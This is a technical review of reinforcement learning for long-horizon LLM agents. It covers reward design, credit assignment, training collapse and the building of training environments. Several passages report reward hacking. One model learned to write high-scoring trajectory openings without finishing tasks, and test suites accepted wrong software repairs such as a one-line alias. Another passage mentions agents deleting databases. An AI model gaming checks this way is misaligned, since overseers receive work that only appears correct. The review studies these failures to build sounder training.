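*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenges the common view that learning from outcomes is inherently harder than learning from graded steps. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises the result, the two are equivalent up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The result applies to offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of recorded attempts. It also assumes good coverage, meaning that the situations and actions a good policy would need appear often enough in those recordings. The practical difference could still be large, since a factor of the number of steps squared is 10,000 for a 100-step task.

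*The Deterministic Horizon* reports a result less favourable to outcome labels in a related problem, where a model learns to check chains of reasoning with no redundant steps. The advantage of step-by-step labels grows roughly as n / log n for a chain of n steps. In an experiment with 20-step chains, step-by-step labels were 6.7 times as efficient as outcome labels.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, also study offline learning with good coverage, and show that the difficulty of learning from a final grade depends on what the grade measures. If the grade is the sum of hidden rewards for each step, replacing the step rewards with one total makes learning harder by a factor of H, the number of steps, and no method can avoid this. If the grade is a pass only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order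 of 2^H attempts.

Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, and the recordings come from an agent that chose at random. The right option appears about half the time at every step, so the recordings cover each step very well. But only about one recording in a million has all 20 right options, and all the others get the same grade.

A software repair that has to pass every test is closer to this second case than to a sum. However, the proof describes the worst case for a learner that starts with no idea which options are right and must learn from old recordings. A language model starts with good guesses, can often correct a mistake, and makes new attempts as it improves, so the result can't be used to estimate how many attempts a real agent needs. But it does mean that good coverage of individual steps doesn't guarantee that pass/fail grades will be enough.

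### Examples before practice

The usual way to raise a very low pass rate is to fine-tune the model on successful examples before reinforcement learning begins. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, did this with TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent searches for travel options, such as transport and accommodation, then writes an itinerary. It succeeds only if the itinerary obeys every commonsense rule and every hard constraint, such as the budget.

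The starting models, three sizes of Qwen2.5, almost never succeeded. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, over 99% of groups of eight would provide no signal. The researchers had a stronger DeepSeek model attempt 5,000 requests, kept 1,198 successful trajectories, and fine-tuned the Qwen models on them. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to 19.7%. At this higher rate, only about 17% of groups would provide no signal if all tasks were equally hard.

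Reinforcement learning then raised success much further. The team compared four rewards: a dense one that summed all the partial scores, a semi-sparse one that gave credit only for satisfying a whole category of rules, a sparse one that gave credit only for complete success, and a staged one that moved from dense to sparse during training.

| Model size (parameters) | After examples only | Dense | Semi-sparse | Sparse | Staged |
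|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards alone are insufficient, because the sparse reward never performed best. But it was never more than 3.3 points behind the best reward, and it beat two of the other three at the largest model size. With 1,000 test requests, chance alone could produce differences of that size. A better reading is that the choice of reward mattered little once the examples had raised the models' very low initial scores. The tasks were also fairly short, with example trajectories averaging about nine tool calls.

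The difficulty of the training tasks had a larger effect. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% after training on the same number of hard ones. The researchers attribute the lower score to the shortage of successful attempts. Discarding groups with no signal raised the smallest model's score from 30.1% to 36.9% with the semi-sparse reward, but it did not help the two larger models.

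Dense rewards may also hurt performance outside the training environment. The team tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, with a search engine as the only tool. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 41.9% to 36.7% after training with the dense reward, and rose slightly to 42.9% with the semi-sparse reward. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting caused by rewards that were too dense and task-specific. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also lowered the score, to 38.7%, and the dense reward caused no such loss in the smaller models.

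In this study, a stronger model could supply the warm-up examples. But developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to copy, and people may need days to demonstrate a long task.

### Partial credit

When complete successes are rare, partial credit can distinguish between failures. Mehta and colleagues, who used no warm-up examples, graded software tasks with two sets of hidden tests. One set checks the requested change, and the other checks that existing features still work. The reward is the fraction of the first set that passes, but it drops to zero if any test in the second set fails. An agent that passes 3 of 12 tests for the requested change scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but fails a test of an existing feature scores zero. This penalty removes any incentive to break existing features in order to add new ones.

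Suppose four attempts at a task with 12 requirements meet 6, 9, 9 and 12 of them, but the fourth attempt also breaks an existing feature. Under a pass/fail reward, all four fail and the model learns nothing. With partial credit, and zero for breaking a feature, the rewards are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which give advantages of 0, 0.82, 0.82 and −1.63.

The untrained model's failed attempts were often partly successful. When it failed a DeepSWE task, it still passed a median of 86% of the tests for the new feature, and 84% of its failures broke nothing that had worked before. Pass/fail grading would give these attempts the same reward as ones that achieved nothing. However, the paper describes a single training run, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

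GRPO can also exaggerate small differences in partial credit, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of a group scores 0.50 and the other half 0.52, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed completely and half had passed. When the difference comes from luck or a flawed test, the model learns from noise.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same company, shows that partial credit can make many more tasks usable, but that this increase can be misleading. The tasks covered office work and other professional software. With four attempts per task, 16.8% of tasks had at least one complete success, while 82.7% had at least one attempt that earned some reward.

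The second figure overstates how much the model could learn, because low-scoring attempts got a minimum reward for effort as well as credit for meeting the grader's criteria. They got 0.05 for each of the first six tool calls, plus small additions for finishing normally and using a variety of tools, so a single tool call counted as "some reward". If every attempt in a group got the maximum for effort, 0.40, their rewards would all be the same and the group would again provide no signal.

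Rewarding effort or partial progress can also lead the model to pursue the partial reward instead of the task. The team had first tried rewarding prefixes, the opening portions of a trajectory. The model learned to produce openings that scored well instead of completing the task, so the team switched to one reward for the whole trajectory.

### Measuring progress against a known answer

Hu and colleagues tried to build a progress reward that is harder to exploit. They start with the correct answer, such as a complete database for a retail warehouse. A program turns it into input files and damages them in known ways, such as by duplicating or removing records. The agent has to restore the database from the damaged files. Because the correct result of every stage is known, the program can check the agent's progress without a human or another model as judge. The researchers made 1,170 environments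 this way, in seven fields that include software, mathematics and security.

After each turn, the program gives the agent's files a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. A stage earns no more credit than the weakest of the stages it depends on, so the agent cannot skip ahead. The reward for each turn is the change in Φ, so destroying finished work costs as much as completing it earned. Over a trajectory, the changes add up to the final value of Φ, and the total reward is:

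R = (1 if the agent passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final Φ

A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so partial progress can never earn more than success.

The method adapts an older technique, potential-based reward shaping, which sets Φ to zero at the end of every attempt. This guarantees that the extra rewards leave the best strategy unchanged, but it also makes them cancel out over a whole trajectory. Eight failed attempts would again have equal totals, and GRPO could not learn from comparing them. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final Φ, even though this changes the objective. To limit cheating, they check that 14 known ways of gaming each task earn no credit, and they keep the code that scores progress separate from the code that decides whether the agent passed.

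For example, in one group of eight attempts at a warehouse task, every attempt scored zero under the pass/fail reward. Two submitted an incomplete database, and five ran out of room in the model's context. The remaining attempt built the complete database but never submitted it. Under the progress reward, that attempt earned 0.25 and the others earned less, so the model could learn from the group.

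To isolate the effect of the reward, the team trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same environments with and without progress scores. They tested it on the computing and mathematics tasks of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Pass/fail rewards left the average graded score unchanged at 25%. Progress rewards raised it to 29% and used about half as much computing time per training step. The share of tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%, but this was an increase from only one task to two out of 18.

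How the reward was calculated also mattered. When the researchers rewarded the agent at every turn for its level of progress, instead of for the change in its progress, it repeatedly received the same reward for staying in a good position. More of its attempts then ran out of context before it submitted anything.

Larger models also improved with progress rewards, although the paper gives no comparable scores for the same models trained with pass/fail rewards. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 12% to 16% on the Agents' Last Exam tasks, and from 4% to 10% on 18 selected tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of long command-line tasks that the team did not train on. Claude Opus 5 scored 52% on the same 18 tasks.

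Training GLM-5.3-Flash, an even larger model, raised its single-attempt success rate on that selection from 29% to 37%, but its best-of-five rate stayed at 56%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made this model more reliable at tasks it could already solve. That is roughly what one would expect from the replies to Ord. Denser rewards let a model learn from failed attempts, but reinforcement learning can turn those failures into successes only if the best of them already come close enough.

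## Credit assignment and unstable training over many turns

Even when some attempts succeed, the final grade does not show which actions were responsible. Working this out is called credit assignment, and GRPO does very little of it. It gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so training encourages the mistakes in successful attempts and discourages the good actions in failed ones.

### Six turns of a repair

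Take the earlier case in which one of four attempts at the calendar repair succeeds. Two of the attempts might go like this, with the advantages that GRPO gives their actions:

| Turn | Attempt that passes (1.73 per action) | Attempt that fails (−0.58 per action) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the date-handling code | Searches for the date-handling code |
| 2 | Opens an unrelated file | Opens the right file |
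| 3 | Opens the right file | Writes a script that triggers the crash |
| 4 | Fixes the function and the code that relies on it | Fixes the function |
| 5 | Runs the project's tests | Reruns the script, which now finishes |
| 6 | Submits | Submits without running the project's tests |

Training on these attempts makes the agent more likely to open the unrelated file. It also makes the agent less likely to repeat five sensible actions from the failed attempt, along with the hasty submission that caused the failure.

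Over many groups, these errors tend to cancel. If all four attempts begin with the same search, the advantages assigned to that search add up to zero. The model will also open the unrelated file in some failed attempts, and if doing so lowers the chance of success, it will happen in a larger share of failed attempts than of successful ones. So training pushes the model in roughly the right direction on average, but the signal from each attempt is very noisy.

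Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show where the noise comes from by splitting a trajectory's credit at any one turn into three parts:

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

R is the final reward, and μ is its average over all attempts. V is the expected reward just before the action, and Q is the expected reward just after it. Q − V is therefore what the action contributed. V − μ reflects what happened earlier in the attempt, and R − Q reflects everything that happened later.

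In the example, μ is 0.25. If fixing the function raised the failed attempt's chance of passing from 40% to 65%, the fix deserves a credit of 0.25. But the attempt scored zero, so the sum is (0 − 0.65) + (0.65 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.25) = −0.25, and training discourages the fix even though it was the most useful action in the attempt.

The more turns a task has, the harder it is to tell how much each action contributed to the result. If all turns matter equally and independently, each accounts for a sixth of the variation in results on a six-turn task, but only 1% on a 100-turn task. Telling a good action from a bad one then takes about 17 times as many attempts. Each attempt is also about 17 times as long, so the total number of actions grows nearly 280-fold. The increase may be smaller on real tasks, because a few actions often determine the result.

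### How training collapses

Noise alone would only make training slow. In practice, training often improves an agent for a while and then ruins it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, studied this in four environments:

- Bandit, a single choice between options with random payoffs;
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in which some moves cannot be undone;
- Frozen Lake, a grid the agent has to cross although its moves sometimes go astray;
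- WebShop, the simulated online shop.

They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the first three and a 3-billion-parameter version on WebShop, with at most five turns per attempt. They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from each point in a trajectory.

On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both brought early gains and then collapsed, although PPO reached higher scores and collapsed later. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, possibly because random moves make the reward hard for PPO's critic to predict. Both algorithms worked on WebShop, where the model did fairly well from the start.

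Early in training on Bandit, the model gave varied reasons for its choices, but later it repeated the same few phrases. The researchers call this an echo trap. Training reinforces whatever wording happened to earn rewards, so the model produces more of it, and later training has little other wording to reinforce. Bandit tasks have only one turn, so long trajectories cannot be the only cause.

With PPO on Frozen Lake, an early sign of the collapse was a sharp fall in the spread of rewards within groups at about step 40. The average reward did not fall until about step 90. Groups whose rewards are all the same provide no training signal, so the team tried training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. Keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it, though GRPO benefited less from this filtering.

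Varied wording does not guarantee that training is healthy, however. Wang, Gui and colleagues, in *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model's reasoning can keep varying while losing its connection to the task. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning is:

H(Z) = H(Z | X) + I(X; Z)

H(Z | X) measures how much the model's reasoning varies for the same input, and I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. If a model writes differently worded but generic reasoning each time, H(Z | X) is high but I(X; Z) is close to zero.

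Larger models can collapse too. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions by using four commands to explore a database of facts. The share of answers grounded in the tool's results rose from 3.8% to 9.6% over 250 steps, then fell to zero within 50 steps. This happened with all four random seeds.

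### Lost skill or broken format

When a model's score falls to zero, the model may have lost its skill, or it may still have the skill but produce output the harness cannot read. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* that the problem is mainly the output format.

Researchers used GRPO to train two small Qwen models on 300 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and tested them on the remaining tasks. The average score fell from 3.5% to zero for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 12.5% to 1.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Both models use control tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends. During training, these tokens began to appear in ordinary replies. Eventually the smaller model produced little except a token that opens a tool call, followed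 by one that ends the turn.

The researchers then tested the collapsed model on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, in two formats. It scored zero in the format used for training, while the untrained model scored 31.6%. In ACEBench's own format, the collapsed model scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. The model could evidently still call tools, and the training format triggered the failure.

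But this evidence covers only single calls. The model scored zero on the multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's own format both before and after training, so the test cannot show whether training preserved any skill at longer interactions.

To prevent the collapse, Hao and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on correct solutions to the tasks that the model had failed every time. The two models then scored 20.0% and 23.25% in the training format, each 3.25 points higher than with fine-tuning on examples alone. But the method lowered the smaller model's score in ACEBench's own format, which was unfamiliar to it, from 26.0% to 8.75%.

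*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* explains the collapse of search agents differently. It reports that the probability of correct responses stagnates or falls along with that of incorrect ones, and that the decline then reinforces itself. The two explanations may be compatible. Probabilities sum to one, so a model that assigns less to complete responses must assign more to other outputs, such as empty tool calls.

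### Acting in one context and learning in another

Some instability may come from the training software. On long tasks, the harness often shortens or summarises the history to fit the model's context. Li and colleagues point out that training systems may then compute the update from the full history instead of the shortened version the model was given when it acted.

Training an agent on its full history when it acted on a summary distorts GRPO's updates. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the model produced it, and limits the effect of ratios far from 1. Suppose a one-token action had a probability of 0.5 given the summary but has a probability of 0.2 given the full history. The ratio is 0.4, as if training had already made the action much less likely, although the model has not changed. With a limit of 20% either way,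 the update for a good action is only 40% as strong as it should be. A bad action gets no update, because its probability appears to have already fallen past the limit.

Hao and colleagues may have introduced a small mismatch of this kind in their own experiment. They inserted an empty reasoning block before each action to turn off Qwen3's reasoning, then removed the block for the update.

While a long attempt is still running, training on shorter attempts may already have changed the model, so the long attempt comes from an outdated version. An exact correction would take the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the outdated one, then multiply these ratios over the whole trajectory. If every ratio is 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, which is far too large to use. Standard methods limit each token's ratio separately, which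 keeps updates small but does not correct the mismatch between the two versions.

To address the mismatch, RTPO records the exact context the model saw and reuses it in the update. To improve credit assignment, it starts from the last turn and works backwards. At each turn, it restores the environment to its state at that point, samples several alternative actions, and continues each one to the end. All the alternatives start from the same situation, so earlier actions cannot affect the comparison. Li and colleagues report improvements of 21.5% over methods that score whole trajectories and 10.8% over other turn-level methods.

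Recording the context takes little compute on a task of any length, but trying out alternatives takes far more as tasks get longer. With seven alternatives at every turn, each run to the end of the task, a six-turn task requires 147 extra turns and a 100-turn task requires more than 35,000. A GRPO group of eight attempts needs only 48 turns in total for the six-turn task and 800 for the 100-turn task. Trying alternatives also requires restoring the environment to its state at each turn, which is easy with a folder of code but often impossible with a live website.

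### How training can damage tool use

Uniform credit can also penalize a whole class of actions. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a version of GRPO that averages rewards over turns, so attempts with more turns weigh more in the average. The paper shows that the total advantage of tool-call tokens in a group is negative whenever failed attempts contain more of these tokens per turn than successful ones.

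Suppose two attempts succeed in two turns each, using 40 tool-call tokens per attempt, and two fail after four turns each, using 160 per attempt. The average reward per turn is 1/3, which gives advantages of 1.41 for the successes and −0.71 for the failures. Summed over the tool-call tokens, the advantages come to 80 × 1.41 − 320 × 0.71, or about −113, so the update penalizes tool calls overall even though half of the attempts succeeded.

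Failed attempts tend to contain more tool calls because a model usually tries again after a call fails. If the final answer is wrong, training discourages the retries, including those that worked. Many training systems also give every token equal weight, which increases the influence of long failures. In the paper's experiments, this weighting turned positive credit for tool calls negative in 73.6% of batches.

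The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a tool. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but more of its calls failed. This differs from the tool avoidance described earlier, in which a thinking model stopped making calls.

The proposed correction, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. First, when the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group add up to a negative total, TACA raises each by the same amount to bring the total to zero. Because the increase is equal (0.28 in the example), calls in successful attempts still have higher advantages than calls in failed ones. Second, TACA compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly. Third, it retrains the model on calls from earlier successes. Compared with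 GRPO, TACA raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 4.61 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's success rate on WebShop rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Instead of restoring earlier states, a trainer can look for states that several attempts happened to reach. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, built an algorithm called GiGPO on this idea. It works as follows:

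1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting state, and each attempt gets an overall advantage, as in GRPO.
2. The algorithm finds identical states, such as the same web page, across all the attempts and within each one. It groups together the actions that the agent took from each state.
3. Each action gets a return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ for every turn of delay.
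4. Within each state's group, an action's step advantage is its return minus the group's average. One version of the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation.
5. The action's final advantage is the attempt's overall advantage plus the step advantage.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back to the results, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it moves to the next page and never finds the product. If γ = 0.95 and the agent buys the first item one turn after opening it, the discounted returns are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and zero for moving to the next page. Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives step advantages of 0.35, 0.25 and −0.60.

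GiGPO ranks the items correctly, but it gives the wrong item almost as much credit as the right one because the agent recovered from the mistake. GiGPO still learns from final results, so its credit estimates become accurate only when enough attempts pass through the same state for luck in later steps to average out.

Feng and colleagues tested the algorithm with two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaging over three runs. The GiGPO scores below are from the version that does not divide by the standard deviation:

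| Algorithm | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

GiGPO improved on GRPO by 9 to 13 points, and its extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step. On WebShop, GiGPO's score with the smaller model nearly matches TACA's 67.2%, although TACA corrects a different fault. Gains on this benchmark therefore do little to show which diagnosis is right.

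GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, where an attempt can last up to 50 steps, over 65% of the state groups contained more than one action, partly because untrained agents keep returning to the same states. In a software project, two agents that have made different edits may never be in the same state again. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that GiGPO then reduces to GRPO, and suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones. Matching can be misleading even when the pages are identical, because an agent that has already rejected the second item knows more than one that has just arrived.

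### Predicting and checking progress

A critic can assign credit to individual steps even when states do not recur. If it predicts a 40% chance of success before the calendar fix and 65% after it, the fix gets a credit of 0.25 even if the attempt later fails. But the critic has to learn these predictions from the same sparse final grades. In Feng and colleagues' results, PPO did far worse than GRPO with the smaller model on ALFWorld, and slightly better with the larger one on both benchmarks. Along with *RAGEN*'s mixed results, this suggests that a critic helps only when it can predict success well, which is hardest on long and unpredictable tasks. A critic also adds a second network to train.

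A process verifier checks pieces of the agent's work directly. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules to test items such as quotations, equations and programs. The rules check whether a quotation appears in its source, for example, or whether an equation holds. Each turn earns credit for the checks it passes, up to a total P of 1 for the trajectory. If E is the grade for the final answer, also between 0 and 1, the total reward is:

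R = wE + (1 − w)P

For the first 50 updates, w is 1, so only the final answer counts. After that, the program draws a random w between 0 and 1 for each group. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 60.18% with this method and 57.73% with ordinary GRPO.

Xu and colleagues note that passing a check establishes only the property it tests. An agent can quote a source accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. When w is 0.1, their formula gives a reward of 0.9 to a wrong answer that passes every check and only 0.1 to a correct answer that passes none. The progress reward in the previous section avoided this by capping partial credit at 0.25.

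Many tasks have no reliable rule for judging a step, and some have no known answer either. In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use agreement between attempts instead. They group final answers that mean the same thing and weight each group by its size and by how well the retrieved documents support it. A turn earns credit if it makes the attempt's eventual answer more probable, in proportion to the weight of that answer's group.

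The method can fail when most attempts agree on the same wrong answer. If five of eight attempts give that answer and the other three are correct, support from the documents has to multiply the correct answer's relative weight by more than 5/3 to overcome the majority. On seven sets of search questions, the method beat others that used no answer key. Its average score came close to but did not reach that of a method that graded final answers against the key, so finer credit for each turn did not fully make up for the missing key.

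### Longer searches

The evidence for most of these fixes comes only from small models on fairly short tasks. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained an agent on much longer tasks. The agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, uses a web search engine that is sensitive to wording, so it often has to rephrase a query many times. In tests, the trained agent made an average of 54.9 tool calls per question, and it made more than about 97 in 5% of its attempts.

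Training was stable only when the agent's context limit was large enough. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, many attempts ran out of context, the reward fell to near zero, and the agent learned to stop early. It gave a valid answer only 67% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the limit was 128,000 tokens.

When the agent kept every search result in its context, the reward stayed flat during training. The solution was to keep all of the agent's reasoning and actions, but only the five most recent tool results. Accuracy on XBench, a set of search questions, was 51.1% for the original model, 49.6% after training with every result kept, and 59.8% after training with only the five most recent. The gains over the original model on two other benchmarks were smaller, at 3.9 and 2.1 points.

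Discarding old results can lose evidence in the longest searches. The researchers found 55 attempts in which a discarded result had contained evidence for the answer. The agent's notes preserved that evidence in 44 of them. The other 11 all had more than 40 tool calls.

The reward also includes a bonus for searching, designed so that the agent cannot earn it through pointless calls alone. Each search call increases the reward for the answer by 0.5%, up to a total of 15%, so a completely wrong answer earns no bonus however many searches the agent makes.

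Nong and colleagues used uniform credit rather than turn-level credit, and they computed the update from the shortened context that the agent had seen. Uniform credit therefore does not prevent learning at 50 to 100 tool calls, at least when the training software handles the context properly. It may still slow learning.

None of these experiments tests a fix on tasks of hundreds of turns. Recording the agent's context and removing old tool results should still work at that length, although the agent will need better notes. Turn-level credit is less certain to work. Its benefits should grow with the number of turns, but so do the compute needed to try alternatives and, in most realistic environments, the chance that no two attempts reach the same state.

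## Environments: complexity, cost and faulty graders

A competition problem needs only a statement and an answer key. An agent also needs something to act on, and someone has to build it. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the surrounding context that determines what those actions do. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. To be useful for training, an environment has to supply:

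- a starting state that the developer can restore exactly, because GRPO compares attempts that began from the same point;
- tools that change that state;
- observations like those the agent will meet in real use;
- a task that the agent can finish within its limits on turns and context;
- a grader that rewards good work and nothing else.

Barber and Denain's examples of environments include copies of Airbnb and Excel, and a software project with a bug to fix. One copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while an environment built around a software project often contains only one task.

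### One repair task, from construction to grading

Suppose a developer turns the calendar repair into a training task. They copy the code from just before the project's programmers fixed the crash and install it in a container, an isolated software package that starts fresh for every attempt. The bug report becomes the prompt. The tests that the programmers wrote for their fix become the grader, and the agent never sees them. The developer then checks that these tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmers' fix, known as the reference fix.

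Many candidate tasks fail during construction. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training framework developed mainly at Huawei, began with 36,884 software tasks. Simple rules cut these to 22,806, and trial builds and gradings cut them to 21,681. In about 2.5% of the tasks inspected, the grader applied the reference fix by mistake, so an agent could pass without repairing anything.

An attempt can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the score on validation tasks fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because the task set-up was failing and only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the grader, though the drop looked like a collapse in training. In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after one turn because the software could not parse the model's tool calls. The team excludes attempts that end in set-up failures or timeouts, because GRPO would otherwise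 penalize the agent's actions when a container broke. These attempts made up 2.4% to 7.1% of the total, depending on the harness.

A grader can pass a wrong repair or fail a correct one. If a test of the calendar checks only that the program no longer crashes, an agent can pass by silently deleting the event. If the test requires an error message in exact words that the bug report never gave, a correct repair fails. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) considers graders that have no network access and hold only the software packages that the reference fix needs. A correct repair that needs a different version of a package may fail to build, and then it earns the same reward as a wrong one.

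### What makes an environment complex

As in the calendar repair, the agent sees only part of an environment's state. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) represents an environment as a database and a set of tools that read or change it. To book a flight, the agent has to check for seats, make the booking and update a calendar, keeping track of how each action changes the database. It also has to infer what the user wants.

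Large observations use up the agent's context. A search of a big project can return thousands of lines, of which only two or three matter. Deleting old results makes room but can lose evidence, as it did for the search agent in the previous section.

Comparisons within a group of attempts are unfair when the environment's responses are random or change over time. Suppose a website fails on 20% of attempts, whatever the agent does. Even if eight attempts are equally good, there is an 83% chance that at least one fails, and GRPO then reinforces the successful attempts over the failed ones although they were no better. Developers can avoid this by training on a stable copy of the website, but the agent gets no practice with unstable ones. The copies can also be poor, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many developers use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

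Irreversible actions are a problem in training because the developer discards the container, along with any damage done inside it, after each attempt. An agent that deletes a customer database is therefore penalized only if the grader checks for the damage. A developers' guide from the chip maker NVIDIA suggests an explicit penalty for unsafe actions, but the developer has to anticipate which actions those are.

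Tasks that involve other people are hard to reproduce because people answer slowly, change their minds and know things that the agent doesn't. Language models can stand in for people, but Dong and colleagues warn that environments simulated by language models often behave differently from real ones. In their formal description of training, an attempt typically ends when the agent sends the user a message, so the agent gets little practice at responding to replies.

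### How many attempts fit in a month

Du and colleagues measured 3,699 attempts at software tasks and found that the average attempt took 920 seconds, or about 15 minutes. The agent's own work took 91% of that time. Grading took 36 seconds on average, but more than 15 minutes in the slowest 1% of cases.

Longer tasks reduce both the number of attempts and the number of times the model can learn from them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, a project led by the data company Snowflake, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on unmodified software tasks. It reached its best score after 340 updates and 43,520 attempts, or 128 attempts per update. The table applies the same number of updates to attempts of different lengths, assuming that each update waits for attempts by the newest version of the model:

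| Length of one attempt | Attempts in 30 days, one at a time | Attempts in 30 days, 1,000 at once | Time for 340 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 21,600 | 21.6 million | 11 hours |
| 2 hours | 360 | 360,000 | 28 days |
| 2 days | 15 | 15,000 | 680 days |

Running attempts in parallel produces more of them but does not shorten the wait before the model can learn from any of them. Developers can reduce the wait between updates by training on attempts from slightly older versions of the model. Liu and colleagues accepted attempts up to four updates old, which allows about four updates during one attempt and would cut 680 days to about 170. Accepting even older attempts would save more time but increase the mismatch between the model that acted and the model in training.

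Parallel attempts also finish at different times. In one of Du and colleagues' workloads, each batch had to wait for its slowest attempt, which caused 31 stalls with a median length of 39 minutes and a maximum of 136. Letting new attempts start without waiting cut the time per training update from an estimated 1.9 hours to 1.0 hour (adjusted for hardware differences). The part of the system that updates the model still spent 41% to 66% of its time waiting for attempts.

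Attempts can become more expensive as training proceeds. With one harness, the average attempt grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens over three passes through the tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, which builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task.

### A stress test with 160 tasks

When an agent stops improving, either the tasks or the training software may be at fault. To test the software, Liu and colleagues chose 160 tasks that their model, Qwen3.5-4B, had solved at least once in four attempts, and trained it on them repeatedly. If the software works properly, the model should learn to solve nearly all of them and keep solving them.

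Two publicly available training systems, adapted to this model, climbed to a success rate of about 70% and would have seemed sound if training had stopped at that first peak. One collapsed by its eleventh pass through the tasks. The other fell from 70% to 36% within two updates, then recovered.

The rewards were partly at fault. When a model writes a malformed tool call, many harnesses return a hint and let it continue. If the attempt then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed call too. Liu and colleagues started ending attempts at the malformed call, with zero reward, and requiring an explicit submission. The success rate rose to 74.5% but collapsed from the 42nd pass onward.

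The program that reads tool calls had been repairing some malformed ones before the check could catch them. When the team checked the model's raw output instead, the success rate held at around 80%. It rose to about 96% after fixes to the system, which included matching the numerical precision of the software that runs the model to that of the software that trains it, and spreading attempts evenly across machines. Without the corrected check, the system fixes did not prevent collapse.

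### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Liu and colleagues then examined 21,099 tasks from three public collections, of which 17,861 passed the usual check that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. For each task that passed, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B received the reference fix and the tests, wrote plausible but wrong repairs, and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 of these tasks, or 30%, a wrong repair earned the full reward.

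In one example from Snowflake's account of the project, a bug report calls for renaming EnumMeta to EnumType, but the tests check only that the name EnumType exists. An agent can therefore pass all 20 tests with one line that makes EnumType a second name for EnumMeta, without renaming anything.

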